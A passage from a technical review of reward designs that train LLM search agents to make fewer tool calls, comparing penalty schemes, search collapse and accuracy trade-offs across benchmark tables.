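| PopQA | 42.0%, 3.32 | 42.5%, 1.08 | 43.1%, 0.74 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.6%, 4.12 | 36.3%, 1.87 | 31.1%, 0.94 |
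| MuSiQue | 13.5%, 4.29 | 15.2%, 1.94 | 13.0%, 1.22 |
| Bamboogle | 37.5%, 3.64 | 39.1%, 1.83 | 25.0%, 0.78 |

The flat penalty worked best in OTC with PPO, which cut searches by 50% to 68%, lost 0.3 points on NQ and gained on every other dataset. Despite the same penalty on all datasets, it searched nearly twice as often on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue as on the single-hop ones. An agent trained with a flat penalty can therefore still adjust its searching to the difficulty of the question, at least when the model is strong enough and the penalty is moderate.

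With GRPO, the same model averaged less than one search per question on two sets of multi-hop questions. On TriviaQA, it averaged 0.43 searches and lost no accuracy, because it could already answer many of the questions without searching. On Bamboogle, it averaged 0.78 searches, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.0%.

### How far to trust these comparisons

The Bamboogle loss is weaker evidence against the penalty than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested only 64 of the 125 questions, so the fall is from 24 right answers to 16. The two agents also differed in training algorithm, with PPO for the baseline and GRPO for the penalized agent. Without a penalty, Jin and colleagues' 7B model scored 7 points lower on the full Bamboogle set when trained with GRPO than with PPO. The change of algorithm could therefore account for roughly half of the 12.5-point drop.

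Averaged over the seven sets, OTC with PPO scored 39.8%, compared with 38.3% for the rerun 7B Search-R1 baseline. Jin and colleagues originally reported 43.1% for Search-R1 with the same base model. The test sets are not identical, but the 1.5-point gain from the penalty is smaller than the 4.8-point gap between the two Search-R1 results. The savings in searches are measured against a baseline that searched about as often as its limit allowed. On two sets it averaged more than four calls, although the paper gives four as the limit, so the count may include something other than completed searches.

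Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to ask the agent to make every search count, but this probably contributed little. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that models told to use tools only if necessary behaved almost the same as they did with a neutral prompt.

With the 7B model, Wang and colleagues found no question that Search-R1 got wrong and OTC got right by searching more. They interpret this as evidence that large models rely too much on tools, but a simpler explanation is that Search-R1 already searched close to its limit, which left OTC almost no room to search more.

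### Long tasks hold more waste than two-hop questions

Ye and colleagues reran OTC with newer models, Qwen3.5 at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models could search the live web, open pages, run code and read files. Each trained model was compared with its untrained base. On GAIA, the penalty barely hurt performance at any of the three sizes.

| Model | Untrained: success, calls | OTC: success, calls |
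|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 |

The 9B model also read 49% fewer tokens and wrote 26% fewer, so it did not make up for the fewer calls by reasoning at greater length.

On four multi-hop benchmarks, the same 4B agent lost between 6 and 15 points. (Here an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference, so the scores are higher than exact match would give.)

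| Test set | Untrained 4B: success, calls | OTC 4B: success, calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.0%, 3.09 | 52.0%, 1.51 |
| HotpotQA | 45.2%, 2.89 | 30.6%, 0.77 |
| MuSiQue | 21.4%, 6.22 | 15.6%, 1.11 |
| Bamboogle | 47.2%, 2.19 | 33.6%, about 0.5 |

The 27B agent had the same problem. Its success rate on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from about 80% to 66.8%, and it averaged 0.42 calls per question on Bamboogle, although each question needs two facts.

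The difference probably comes from how many calls are wasted on each task. On GAIA, the untrained 9B model reached its limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of its runs, and nearly all of those runs ended in a wrong answer. These runs accounted for 3.11 of its 8.26 calls per question, almost as many as OTC removed in total. Cutting short a run that would fail anyway loses no correct answers. Most HotpotQA questions, by contrast, need only one or two searches, so an agent that learns to make fewer calls soon starts to drop useful ones.

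One reason for caution is that Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC themselves, and it competes with the method they propose. Another is that each multi-hop score comes from a single run, though a loss of 14 points on 500 questions is too large to be chance.

Asking a model to call tools less often, without training it to, has a similarly uneven effect. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found that accuracy fell substantially more per saved call on hard tasks than on easy ones. The stopping rule would predict this for any pressure that ignores difficulty.

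### When productivity rises and accuracy falls

Bamboogle also provides a real example of tool productivity moving in the wrong direction. The three 7B agents in the *OTC* experiments had the following results on its 64 questions.

| Agent | Right answers | Searches | Tool productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 24 | 233 | 0.10 |
| OTC with PPO | 25 | 117 | 0.21 |
| OTC with GRPO | 16 | 50 | 0.32 |

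The agent with the fewest correct answers has the highest productivity of the three. The GRPO agent made 79% fewer searches, so it could have answered only 6 questions correctly and still had higher productivity than Search-R1. Productivity also has no upper limit, so an agent that searched once in a thousand questions and otherwise answered from memory could score very high.

The PPO agent makes 67 more searches than the GRPO agent and gets 9 more answers right, or about 7 extra searches per additional right answer. Search-R1 makes 116 more searches than the PPO agent but gets one fewer answer right. Whether one more right answer justifies 7 more searches depends on the use, but few people would call those searches wasteful.

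Ye and colleagues use a different combined score, the success rate multiplied by the unused share of the 20-call limit. This score has a maximum, and an agent that never succeeds scores zero however few calls it makes. But it still sets a rate at which saved calls make up for lost answers. On MuSiQue, the untrained 4B model (21.4% success, 6.22 calls) and the OTC version (15.6% success, 1.11 calls) both score 0.147, so the saved calls fully offset the loss of more than a quarter of the right answers. For this reason, Ye and colleagues base their main conclusions on success and calls separately.

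Code tools show the same pattern on a small scale. OTC cut a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's code calls per problem on AIME 2024 from 2.0 to 0.6. Productivity rose by about 150%, but the score fell from 26.7% (8 of 30 problems) to 20.0% (6 of 30). On AIME 2025, calls fell from 2.3 to 1.3 and the score from 23.3% to 17.5%. Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary, with no tuning of the settings.

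A penalty can also accompany higher accuracy on the same kind of task. *AdaTIR*, whose reward limits the influence of efficiency relative to correctness, reports 44.4% fewer calls on AIME 2024 and a score 6.6 points above that of an agent trained without a penalty. The gain amounts to only two problems, and the agents could make only one call per problem, which left little room for over-use. Still, together with the 7B results for OTC with PPO, this result shows that fewer calls need not mean lower accuracy. A model that searched too much before training can become more accurate by searching less, since extra results sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones.

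### Search collapse

When Ye and colleagues reran OTC with a 27-billion-parameter model, the agent lost accuracy and also underwent search collapse, in which a model stops calling the search tool altogether. It stopped calling its other tools too, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300 of a 500-step training run. In a 1,000-step run, the agent again ended up making no calls, and its success rate on the training questions also fell.

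This model's GAIA results, 52.1% with 5.57 calls, come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. Using that checkpoint is a fair way to compare methods, but it means a results table can look good even when the training run behind it failed.

The 4B and 9B agents did not collapse. The 27B agent may have collapsed because a larger model knows more, so it can answer more training questions without searching. One correct answer without a search, whether guessed or remembered, makes every call on that question count as excess. The 27B run also used a higher learning rate, 0.00001 against 0.000006, which could have made it less stable. The learning rate can't be the whole cause, because the method Ye and colleagues propose used the same rate at 27B and kept making about three calls per attempt.

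Their explanation is that penalizing calls encourages the agent to stop calling, and GRPO then gives it little incentive to start again.

The penalty can discourage searching even when searching would eventually help. Suppose an agent early in training answers correctly 30% of the time from memory and 32% after one search, because it has not yet learned to write good queries or use the results. With practice, one search would raise its accuracy to 60%. If a correct answer after one search earns 0.87, as in the OTC curve with $c = 4$, the expected rewards are as follows.

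| Stage of training | No search | One search |
|---|---|---|
| Before it has learned to search well | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| After it has learned | 0.30 | 0.52 |

These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is general. The agent can learn to search well only by searching, and at the start every search lowers its reward. If it stops searching before it has learned to do it well, it never reaches the situation in the second row.

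Once search calls are rare, group comparison keeps them rare, because GRPO provides no training signal on a question when every attempt earns the same reward. Such ties are common. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found them in 28% to 45% of groups when they trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics.

Ties of this kind harm training. Across 245 training runs, the share of tied groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy, though much of that may reflect weak models and badly matched problems, which cause both ties and low scores. Better evidence comes from an intervention by He and colleagues, who added made-up rewards to the statistics of tied groups so that the attempts no longer had zero advantage. This raised a 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 67.2%.

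When attempts at the same question differ in their number of search calls, a penalty on calls breaks ties among the correct attempts in favor of the one with the fewest. Without the penalty, a tie does not push the agent toward fewer searches. Once no attempt makes a call, the penalty is the same for all of them and no longer affects how they compare. Any remaining differences come from whether the agent remembered the answer, so training can improve its recall or its guessing but cannot teach it to search.

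A rough calculation shows how hard it is for an agent to recover once it has almost stopped searching. Ye and colleagues used groups of eight attempts, so at 0.01 calls per attempt, at most about 8% of groups contain an attempt that searched. If all eight answers in such a group are right, seven from memory and one after a search, the searching attempt earns slightly less than the others. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this into an advantage of −2.65, whatever the size of the penalty. To earn +2.65 instead, the searching attempt would have to be right on a question that the other seven got wrong. The agent therefore needs to make one of its rare searches on a question it can't answer from memory, and use the result well, before training encourages searching.

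To prevent this, Ye and colleagues add a stored successful run, including its calls, to every group, and they remove the reward for saving calls when the agent has found no evidence. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns more generally that aggressive efficiency penalties can destabilize training and lower final performance. It also argues against a small fixed limit on calls, the obvious alternative, because that cuts off valid runs on problems that need several calls.

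### Collapse without a penalty

Papers use the word "collapse" for more than one kind of failure, and GRPO search agents can fail even without a penalty on search calls. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with the Search-R1 recipe, rewarding only correct answers. In all four, the reward dropped to zero within the first 300 training steps.

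The collapse occurred because GRPO lowers the likelihood of every token in a wrong attempt, including a good first query. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of the wrong attempts began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct attempt, so making those attempts less likely also made the correct query less likely. The likelihood of correct responses stopped rising early, while the reward was still rising, then declined slowly and fell steeply after about step 120. The updates grew until the model produced nonsense.

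The number of valid searches stayed nearly constant until shortly before the end, so this was a general breakdown of the model's output and not search collapse. Removing a call penalty would not fix it. Deng and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discourages drops in the likelihood of good attempts. A strong version of this term prevented the breakdown, and the average score of the 7B base model rose from 35.0% to 48.0%.

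Deng and colleagues' results also suggest that OTC's penalty could have helped the 3B model under GRPO partly by keeping runs short, which would make training more stable. Stabilizing training alone raised that model's average score from 31.2% to 36.0%, close to the 37.0% that OTC reached on its own version of the test sets. Deng and colleagues also found that each additional round of search results lowered the likelihood the model assigned to its own next response. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

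The 3B base model came closer to search collapse without any penalty. It was rewarded for correct answers, but even with steadier training it tended to stay at one search, which was too few for the questions. When Deng and colleagues protected the reasoning and search text more strongly than the text of the final answer, the model searched further, and its score on MuSiQue rose from 8.2% to 19.7%.

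*MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of search disappearing even though it was not penalized. The system is a team of agents that share a 4-billion-parameter model. A Leader splits a question into subtasks, Searchers look up each one and write reports, and an Answerer writes the answer from the reports the Leader selects. In the version that failed, the Searchers learned through GRPO only from whether the final answer was correct. The table tracks this version on a fixed set of 1,000 questions.

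| Training step | Runs that reached an answer | Runs with no search | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.8% | 1.2% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 0.4% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 49.9% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 19.2% |

Between training steps 300 and 400, the team went from searching on almost every question to searching on none. The Searchers kept writing reports but no longer looked anything up. In a separate test of 20,000 runs, 99.5% contained subtasks and reports, but none contained a search. The average score across the seven benchmarks was 17.8%, down from 28.6% before training.

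The Leader earned a bonus of up to a tenth of its reward for search activity in the team's run, and it shares weights with the Searchers. But once no run contained a search, the bonus was zero for every attempt in the group, so it gave GRPO no difference between attempts to learn from, just as with a penalty.

Unfinished runs may have started the decline in searching. At step 300, half of the runs ended without an answer. Skipping the search raised the share that finished to 99%, and even an unsupported answer has some chance of being right. The averages are evidence against this as a full explanation, because the team scored 26.0% when it searched and 21.8% when it did not. The team may still have learned to skip the search on questions where it rarely finished, and this habit would then have spread to other questions through the shared weights. Sun, Zhao and colleagues do not isolate a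 cause, and they report a single run of this version.

When the researchers turned off the Searchers' training signal but kept training the Leader and the Answerer, the team scored 29.8%, slightly more than before training. Training the Searchers on the final answer was therefore worse than not training them. One problem with that signal is that it gives every Searcher in a run the same credit, whether or not the Leader used its report. A simpler pair, one Searcher and one Answerer, reached 36.1% with 2.9 searches per question. Its reward was nine parts correctness and one part bonus for searching, with the bonus going directly to the agent that searched.

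Search-R1 itself learned to search more during training, with a correctness reward and no bonus. So a reward for correctness does not always lead to collapse, and a call penalty is one of several causes. In the team's run, only a count of searches would have revealed the collapse at once. Exact match fell by 4.2 points when searching stopped, less than the 4.9 points it had lost in the previous 100 steps, and the share of finished runs doubled.

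## Penalties adjusted to the difficulty of the question

A flat penalty removed useful searches on two-hop questions and, in one training run, produced a model that called no tools. One fix is to penalize searches less on hard questions, as Apriel-Reasoner's training did for reasoning text. This requires an estimate of each question's difficulty, which search-agent researchers have taken from trial answers, the documents an agent finds, the success rate over several attempts, or a budget set in advance.

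### A trial answer after every search

AutoSearch, the method that Sun, Chong and colleagues built on their fixed-depth experiments, uses the minimal sufficient depth as a training signal. The model gives a trial answer after every search, and the first search that leads to an exact match with the reference marks the needed depth, $t_c$. Search number $t$ then earns

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.025 & \text{if no trial answer is ever right} \\ 0.4/t_c - 0.05 & \text{if } t \le t_c \\ -0.1 & \text{if } t > t_c \end{cases}$$

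The searches up to the needed depth earn a total of $0.4 - 0.05\,t_c$, which is 0.35 for a question that needs one search and 0.25 for one that needs three. On the three-search question, a fourth search lowers the total to 0.15 and a fifth to 0.05. An agent that stops after one or two searches has not answered correctly, so it earns 0.025 or 0.05 for its searches and misses the reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The terms add rather than multiply, but the penalty starts only once the agent could have answered, so the agent loses almost no reward for the extra searches a hard question needs.

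The agent also loses 0.05 for each malformed or repeated search. For each search, it receives the F1 score of its trial answer minus the best F1 score so far, so it loses a full point if a search turns a right trial answer into a completely wrong one.

The table compares a 7-billion-parameter AutoSearch agent with a Search-R1 agent that Sun, Chong and colleagues trained themselves. Each cell gives exact match and the average number of searches.

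| Test set | Search-R1 | AutoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 47.6%, 1.98 | 47.6%, 1.05 |
| TriviaQA | 63.7%, 1.86 | 65.8%, 1.04 |
| PopQA | 45.7%, 1.95 | 46.3%, 1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 43.7%, 2.65 | 42.7%, 1.34 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.7%, 3.15 | 43.6%, 1.58 |
| Bamboogle | 41.1%, 2.56 | 41.9%, 1.53 |
| Average | 46.8%, 2.36 | 48.0%, 1.27 |

AutoSearch made 46% fewer searches than the baseline and lost accuracy only on HotpotQA, by one point. The baseline looks fair, since Jin and colleagues' published figures for the same six sets average 47.0%. But the six sets don't include MuSiQue, the hardest of the usual multi-hop sets, and Sun, Chong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only shallow searching.

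With a 3-billion-parameter model, AutoSearch raised average exact match from 32.9% to 44.3% and cut the average number of searches from 1.52 to 1.36. The efficiency reward contributed little of the accuracy gain. When Sun, Chong and colleagues removed it and kept the other terms, exact match fell only from 44.3% to 43.3%, while the average number of searches rose from 1.36 to 3.28. Exact match on two datasets, NQ and Bamboogle, was slightly higher without it.

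The same experiment gives the best evidence that the efficiency reward taught the agent to adapt. Without the reward, the agent averaged between 3.2 and 3.4 searches on every set, whether single-hop or multi-hop. With it, the average ranged from 1.03 on NQ to 1.83 on Bamboogle.

The efficiency reward also has to be balanced by a reward for what the searches find. Without that second reward (the F1 term), the 3B agent's searches on Bamboogle fell from 1.83 to 1.25, and its average F1 over the six sets fell from 52.4 to 48.7, with the largest loss on HotpotQA. So even a penalty that applies only after a correct trial answer led the agent to search too little.

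### Stopping once the right documents are in hand

*FrugalRAG* (Java, Koundinyan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) bases the needed search depth on evidence instead of answers. Each training question comes with a list of the documents that hold the needed facts. The needed depth is the number of searches the agent takes to retrieve a set share of those documents, whether or not it could answer the question.

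Training begins by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, nine in ten of which use the whole search budget, so that it learns to search widely. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to stop. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the number of searches made and the number needed, as a share of the budget. Stopping late earns a reward of $\log\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}$, kept within fixed limits. With a budget of six, the reward is 1.61 for one extra search, 0.69 for two, 0 for three and −0.69 for four. Stopping exactly on time earns the maximum plus a bonus that grows with the number of searches needed, so the reward is highest for stopping on time on a hard question. A run that never finds enough documents earns at most 0.

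The table gives the accuracy of the final answers according to a judge model, recall (the share of questions for which the retrieved documents contained the reference answer), and the number of searches. The model in the middle row was fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, using only runs that stopped by themselves.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning to search widely | 67.7%, 86.4%, 5.99 | 47.6%, 68.9%, 5.99 | 30.1%, 59.1%, 5.93 |
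| Fine-tuned on runs that stopped | 67.7%, 79.9%, 2.07 | 48.5%, 63.7%, 3.13 | 29.8%, 51.7%, 3.25 |
| FrugalRAG | 68.5%, 82.8%, 2.05 | 48.9%, 63.5%, 2.95 | 33.7%, 54.0%, 3.02 |

Java and colleagues report that reinforcement learning cut searches by about half, but they compare against a model they had trained to use nearly its whole budget. Against the model in the middle row, FrugalRAG saved only 1% to 7% of searches and gained 0.4 to 3.9 points of accuracy. From the first row to the last, the agent found less of the evidence (recall fell by 4 to 5 points) but answered more accurately.

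The agent searched more on harder questions. On MuSiQue it averaged 3.1 searches for two-hop questions, 3.9 for three-hop and 4.2 for four-hop. It also exceeded its training budget on a different task, BrowseComp-Plus, where it made 8 to 11 searches per question and answered 20% to 22% correctly. A 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent made 1.7 searches per question on that task and answered 11% correctly.

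### The success rate of several attempts

GRPO already samples several attempts at each question, so the share that succeed gives an estimate of difficulty without extra sampling. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to set the strength of the efficiency reward in AnySearch, an agent that learns to work within the number of searches the prompt allows. Training budgets range from one to five searches. For the first 100 training steps, the agent sees its remaining budget at every turn. The next 400 steps remove these reminders and more often use the budgets at which the agent does worst.

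A correct answer earns 0.5 plus an efficiency bonus, and a wrong answer earns neither. With $n$ searches used from a budget of $B$, the bonus is

$$\gamma_q \cdot \frac{B-n}{B} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}\right), \qquad \gamma_q = 0.3 \times \text{share of attempts that are correct}$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the fewest and most searches in any correct attempt at the question. If one of five attempts succeeds, the weight $\gamma_q$ is 0.06, and if all succeed it is 0.3.

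For the invented slow, steady question, if the budget is 5, correct attempts use zero to three searches, and 40% of attempts succeed, the scaling gives a weight of 0.12.

| Searches | Chance of success | Expected reward, weight fixed at 0.3 | Expected reward, weight 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.238 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.235 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

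Searching does not increase the agent's reward under the fixed weight, because the gain from extra accuracy equals the lost bonus, but each search raises the reward under the scaled weight.

Sun, Li and colleagues tested this choice on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Qwen3-4B. The last column of the table shows the number of searches per question, calculated by dividing accuracy by tool productivity.

| Weight on the efficiency bonus | Exact match | Tool productivity | Searches per question |
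|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled by the group's success rate | 0.375 | 0.342 | 1.10 |
| Fixed at half the maximum | 0.366 | 0.334 | 1.10 |
| Fixed at the maximum | 0.354 | 0.328 | 1.08 |
| No efficiency reward | 0.348 | 0.226 | 1.54 |

Scaling the weight scored 2.1 points higher than fixing it at its maximum, with practically the same number of searches. This is the only one of these search-agent experiments that isolates the adjustment for difficulty, because the others remove the efficiency reward or compare with a different method. The gain is too large to be chance in the choice of 12,576 test questions, but a second training run might shift either score by a point or so. If the scaled weight had worked simply by protecting searches on hard questions, the average number of searches should have risen. It may instead have moved searches from easy questions to hard ones, or just made training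 steadier.

Even the fixed weight beat having no efficiency reward, scoring 0.6 points higher with 30% fewer searches. Sun, Li and colleagues checked whether the scaled reward made the agent stop too early by comparing agents trained with and without it on each question. The agent trained with the reward correctly answered 417 questions that the other got wrong, and got 77 wrong that the other answered correctly. It had searches left in 41 of those 77 cases, so early stopping could explain errors on at most 0.33% of the test set. That is reassuring about this dataset, although an agent that averages 1.1 searches is already stopping very early on questions that take two to four hops.

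Over the seven usual test sets, with a budget of five, the 7-billion-parameter AnySearch agent averaged 43.1%, compared with 39.7% for a Search-R1 agent that Sun, Li and colleagues prompted with the same budget. However, Jin and colleagues also published an average of 43.1% for Search-R1 with the base version of the same model. The evidence for a gain in economy is therefore stronger than the evidence for a gain in accuracy.

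EAPO, the method in *Learning When Not to Act*, uses the same signal with a larger group. It samples 16 attempts at each question and forbids tools in at least two of them, so that training always shows whether the model can manage alone. If $d$ is the share of attempts that fail, $c$ the number of calls in an attempt and $c_{\min}$ the fewest calls in any correct attempt, the usual reward is multiplied by

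$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c - c_{\min})}$$

A correct attempt that uses two more tool calls than the minimum keeps 14% of its reward if every attempt at the question succeeded, 57% if half did, and 95% if only one in 16 did.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, EAPO raised average exact match on four multi-hop datasets from 35.5% under ordinary GRPO to 41.2%, and cut tool calls from 2.87 to 2.08. On five mathematics datasets, where the agents made only about one call per problem, the number of calls did not fall. An ablation suggests that the reward reduced the number of calls, since without it the agent made 3.49 calls on HotpotQA instead of 1.99, and F1 fell from 54.1 to 51.2. The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to the reward, because EAPO also gives more weight to some tokens than others. *Learning When Not to Act* notes that the benchmarks consist mostly of hard questions, so they are a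 poor test of whether an agent has learned to avoid tools on easy ones.

### A budget fixed before training

A group's success rate changes as the agent learns, so the penalty for a question changes too. Ye and colleagues avoid this in CARE-PO by setting each task's budget once, before training.

1. They start from MiroVerse, a public collection of about 148,000 agent runs, and keep the roughly 64,000 successful ones with at least five tool calls.
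2. A judge model reduces each run to the shortest chain of steps that still supports the answer. The length of the chain becomes the task's budget, and the facts the run took from tool results become a checklist of evidence.
3. A second prompt checks that an agent could really carry out the chain, and sends the budget back for a new estimate if not.
4. They drop tasks whose original run was less than twice as long as the budget, since these leave little to save, and tasks with fewer than two facts to find.

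They trained on 300 of the 1,825 remaining tasks, with budgets of three, four or five calls. The original runs had used seven to twelve.

The reward, introduced earlier, multiplies a value for the result by a factor that compares the cost $u$ with the budget. CARE-PO adds low and high effort settings, which the user selects with a tag in the prompt. The steepness $\gamma$ is 1.5 for low effort and about 0.67 for high, so near the budget each call reduces the reward 2.25 times as much under low effort. For a task with a budget of four, a correct answer receives the following rewards.

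| Correct attempt | Cost $u$ | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 calls, all evidence found | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 4 calls, all evidence found | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 calls, all evidence found | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| No calls, no evidence found | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under high effort, a wrong answer gets 0.18 if the agent made four calls and found two of three facts, but 0 if it made no calls. This partial credit for evidence gives an agent that cannot yet finish a hard task a reason to look things up, which neither OTC nor AnySearch does.

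Finally, the successful original run joins each group of eight attempts as a ninth member. If all eight attempts answer wrongly without calling a tool, they tie at 0. Each then gets an advantage of −0.35, while the original run, which did call tools, gets +2.83. When the agent's own attempts do well, the long original run scores below them, and the algorithm sets its negative advantage to zero so that it does not harm training.

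Ye and colleagues tested the trained models on the 165 GAIA validation questions, three times each. The table compares their success rate and average number of calls with the OTC results from the same experiments.

| Model | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
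| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

In five of the six cases, CARE-PO both raised the success rate and cut the number of calls, and the 9B model under low effort kept its success rate with 59% fewer calls. The effort setting reliably changed the number of calls, but extra calls improved the success rate only for the 9B model. They did not help the 4B model, and the 27B model succeeded more often at the low setting.

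Over half of the 9B model's reduction in calls under low effort came from fewer runs hitting the 20-call limit. The share of runs that hit it was 15.6% for the untrained model and 1.4% for the trained model. A judge model classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as adding no new information, and 21% as necessary.

On long tasks the gains outweighed that loss, but on two-hop questions they did not. Before training, the 9B model made 5.64 calls per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA and answered 75.8% correctly. After training, it answered 63.2% correctly under low effort and 70.4% under high effort. On Bamboogle, the trained model made 0.5 calls per question under low effort and answered 43.2% correctly, against 60.8% with 1.20 calls under high effort. The untrained model outperformed both settings on all four multi-hop sets. At this size, OTC, which uses a moving reference, had a better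 combination of success and calls than CARE-PO on all four.

The 4B model under low effort stayed within 2 points of its untrained success rate on every multi-hop set, with about half the calls, and the 27B model showed no significant loss. Ye and colleagues attribute the 9B result to compression, since this model cut its calls to 23% of the original number, compared with 48% at 4B and 35% at 27B. They don't explain why it cut so many more. The training tasks may have contributed. None had a budget below three calls, so the agent had no practice in telling a question that needs two calls from one that needs none.

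The agents learned during training to make more calls on tasks with larger budgets. By the end, successful 9B attempts averaged 2.16, 2.77 and 2.91 calls on tasks with budgets of three, four and five. Neither the added run nor the fixed budget was ablated, so it is unclear which of them prevented the collapse that occurred with OTC at 27B.

### How each estimate can go wrong

The methods ask for different things before training can begin.

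| Method | Estimate of difficulty | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSearch | First search after which a trial answer is right | Reference answers, and an extra answer after every search |
| FrugalRAG | First search at which enough of the listed documents are in | A list of source documents for each question, but no answers |
| AnySearch | Share of 5 attempts that succeed | Reference answers and several attempts per question |
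| EAPO | Share of 16 attempts that succeed, at least 2 without tools | Reference answers and many attempts per question |
| CARE-PO | Length of the shortest chain a judge model can extract | A successful earlier run, a checkable answer and a judge model |

A success rate measures how often the model gets a question right, not how many searches the question needs. If the model always succeeds on a question that takes four searches, AnySearch applies its full efficiency weight. If it nearly always fails on a question that takes one search because it phrases the query badly, the penalty on extra searches almost vanishes, even though the model doesn't need more searches. EAPO partly corrects the first error by penalizing only calls beyond the number used in the shortest correct attempt.

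A small group of attempts gives a noisy estimate of a question's difficulty. If a model succeeds on 40% of its attempts at a question, a group of five will contain no successes 8% of the time and four or five successes 9% of the time, so the same question can look impossible in one update and easy in another. A group of 16 gives a steadier estimate but requires about three times as many attempts.

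Trial answers can misjudge how many searches a question needs, because of luck or strict scoring. In one of the printed AutoSearch runs, the question is whether Umm Al-Tuyour, Hama Governorate and Sharqliyya are in the same country. The agent put all three names into one query, and none of the three pages returned was about Umm Al-Tuyour or Hama Governorate. It still answered "Yes", which was correct. A coin flip would be right half the time on yes/no questions, so the method will often record a needed depth of one regardless of the evidence. Strict scoring can make the needed depth look too large. A trial answer of "McComb" counts as wrong when the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", so the next search looks necessary. AutoSearch also penalizes a search that confirms an answer by 0.1, which trains the agent not to check its answers as well as not to waste searches.

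The estimates in FrugalRAG and CARE-PO do not account for what a particular model knows. Java and colleagues' agent has to retrieve the listed documents even if it could answer from memory, and it gets no credit for a fact it finds on a page outside the list. CARE-PO gives a 4B model and a 27B model the same budget for the same task, although the number of calls needed depends on the model. Ye and colleagues require only that the budget be achievable, but as the slow, steady question showed, a budget that is too low can reward an agent for stopping early.

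All of these methods have the most trouble with questions the model cannot solve at any depth, perhaps because the answer is not in the document collection. In the data, such a question looks the same as one that needs one more search than the agent made. AutoSearch gives a reward of 0.025 for every search in a run that never produces a right trial answer, so on an unsolvable question it rewards searching up to the limit. Sun, Chong and colleagues found no sign of this extra searching in their averages. Under PPO the reward is tiny beside the other terms, and when they switched to GRPO, which can magnify tiny differences, the average depth fell slightly, from 1.36 to 1.30. FrugalRAG likewise treats every run that misses its documents as one that stopped too early. AnySearch and EAPO do not reward economy when the answer is wrong, so on an unsolvable question they neither encourage nor discourage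 more searches. Only CARE-PO discourages them, since each call that finds nothing lowers the partial credit for what the agent has already found. It can do so because its tasks come from runs that succeeded, so each question is known to be answerable.

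## Penalties on redundant steps only

A budget limits how many searches an agent makes, but the agent still has to choose which ones to drop, and it can choose badly. CARE-PO's 9B agent, for example, dropped some calls it needed. Several methods therefore judge each step separately, and lower the reward for steps that added nothing or raise it for steps that added something. They differ mainly in what they count as redundant.

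### Searches that repeat earlier ones

Repetition is the easiest kind of waste to detect. EVO-RAG's overlap penalty compares each query with earlier queries. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, compare the results, so a reworded query that returns the same pages still counts as a repeat. Search number $t$ earns

$$r_t = G_t - P_t$$

where $P_t$ is the share of the returned documents that the agent has already seen. The gain $G_t$ relies on a list of the documents each question needs. For each one, the method records the closest match so far, measured by shared words, and $G_t$ is the average improvement in those matches.

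Suppose a question needs two documents and each search returns three. A first search that finds one of the two earns about 0.5. Sending the same query again earns −1, because it gains nothing and all three results are repeats. A follow-up that finds the second document and one page already seen earns 0.5 − 0.33, or 0.17. An off-topic search that returns three new pages earns about 0, so the penalty does not apply to that kind of waste.

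Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 19,000 MuSiQue questions with PPO and tested the two terms separately. The table gives exact match averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The 7B runs used an extra reward for queries similar to reference queries.

| Step reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| Redundancy penalty only | 19.0% | 34.0% |
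| Gain only | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Both | 30.0% | 36.2% |

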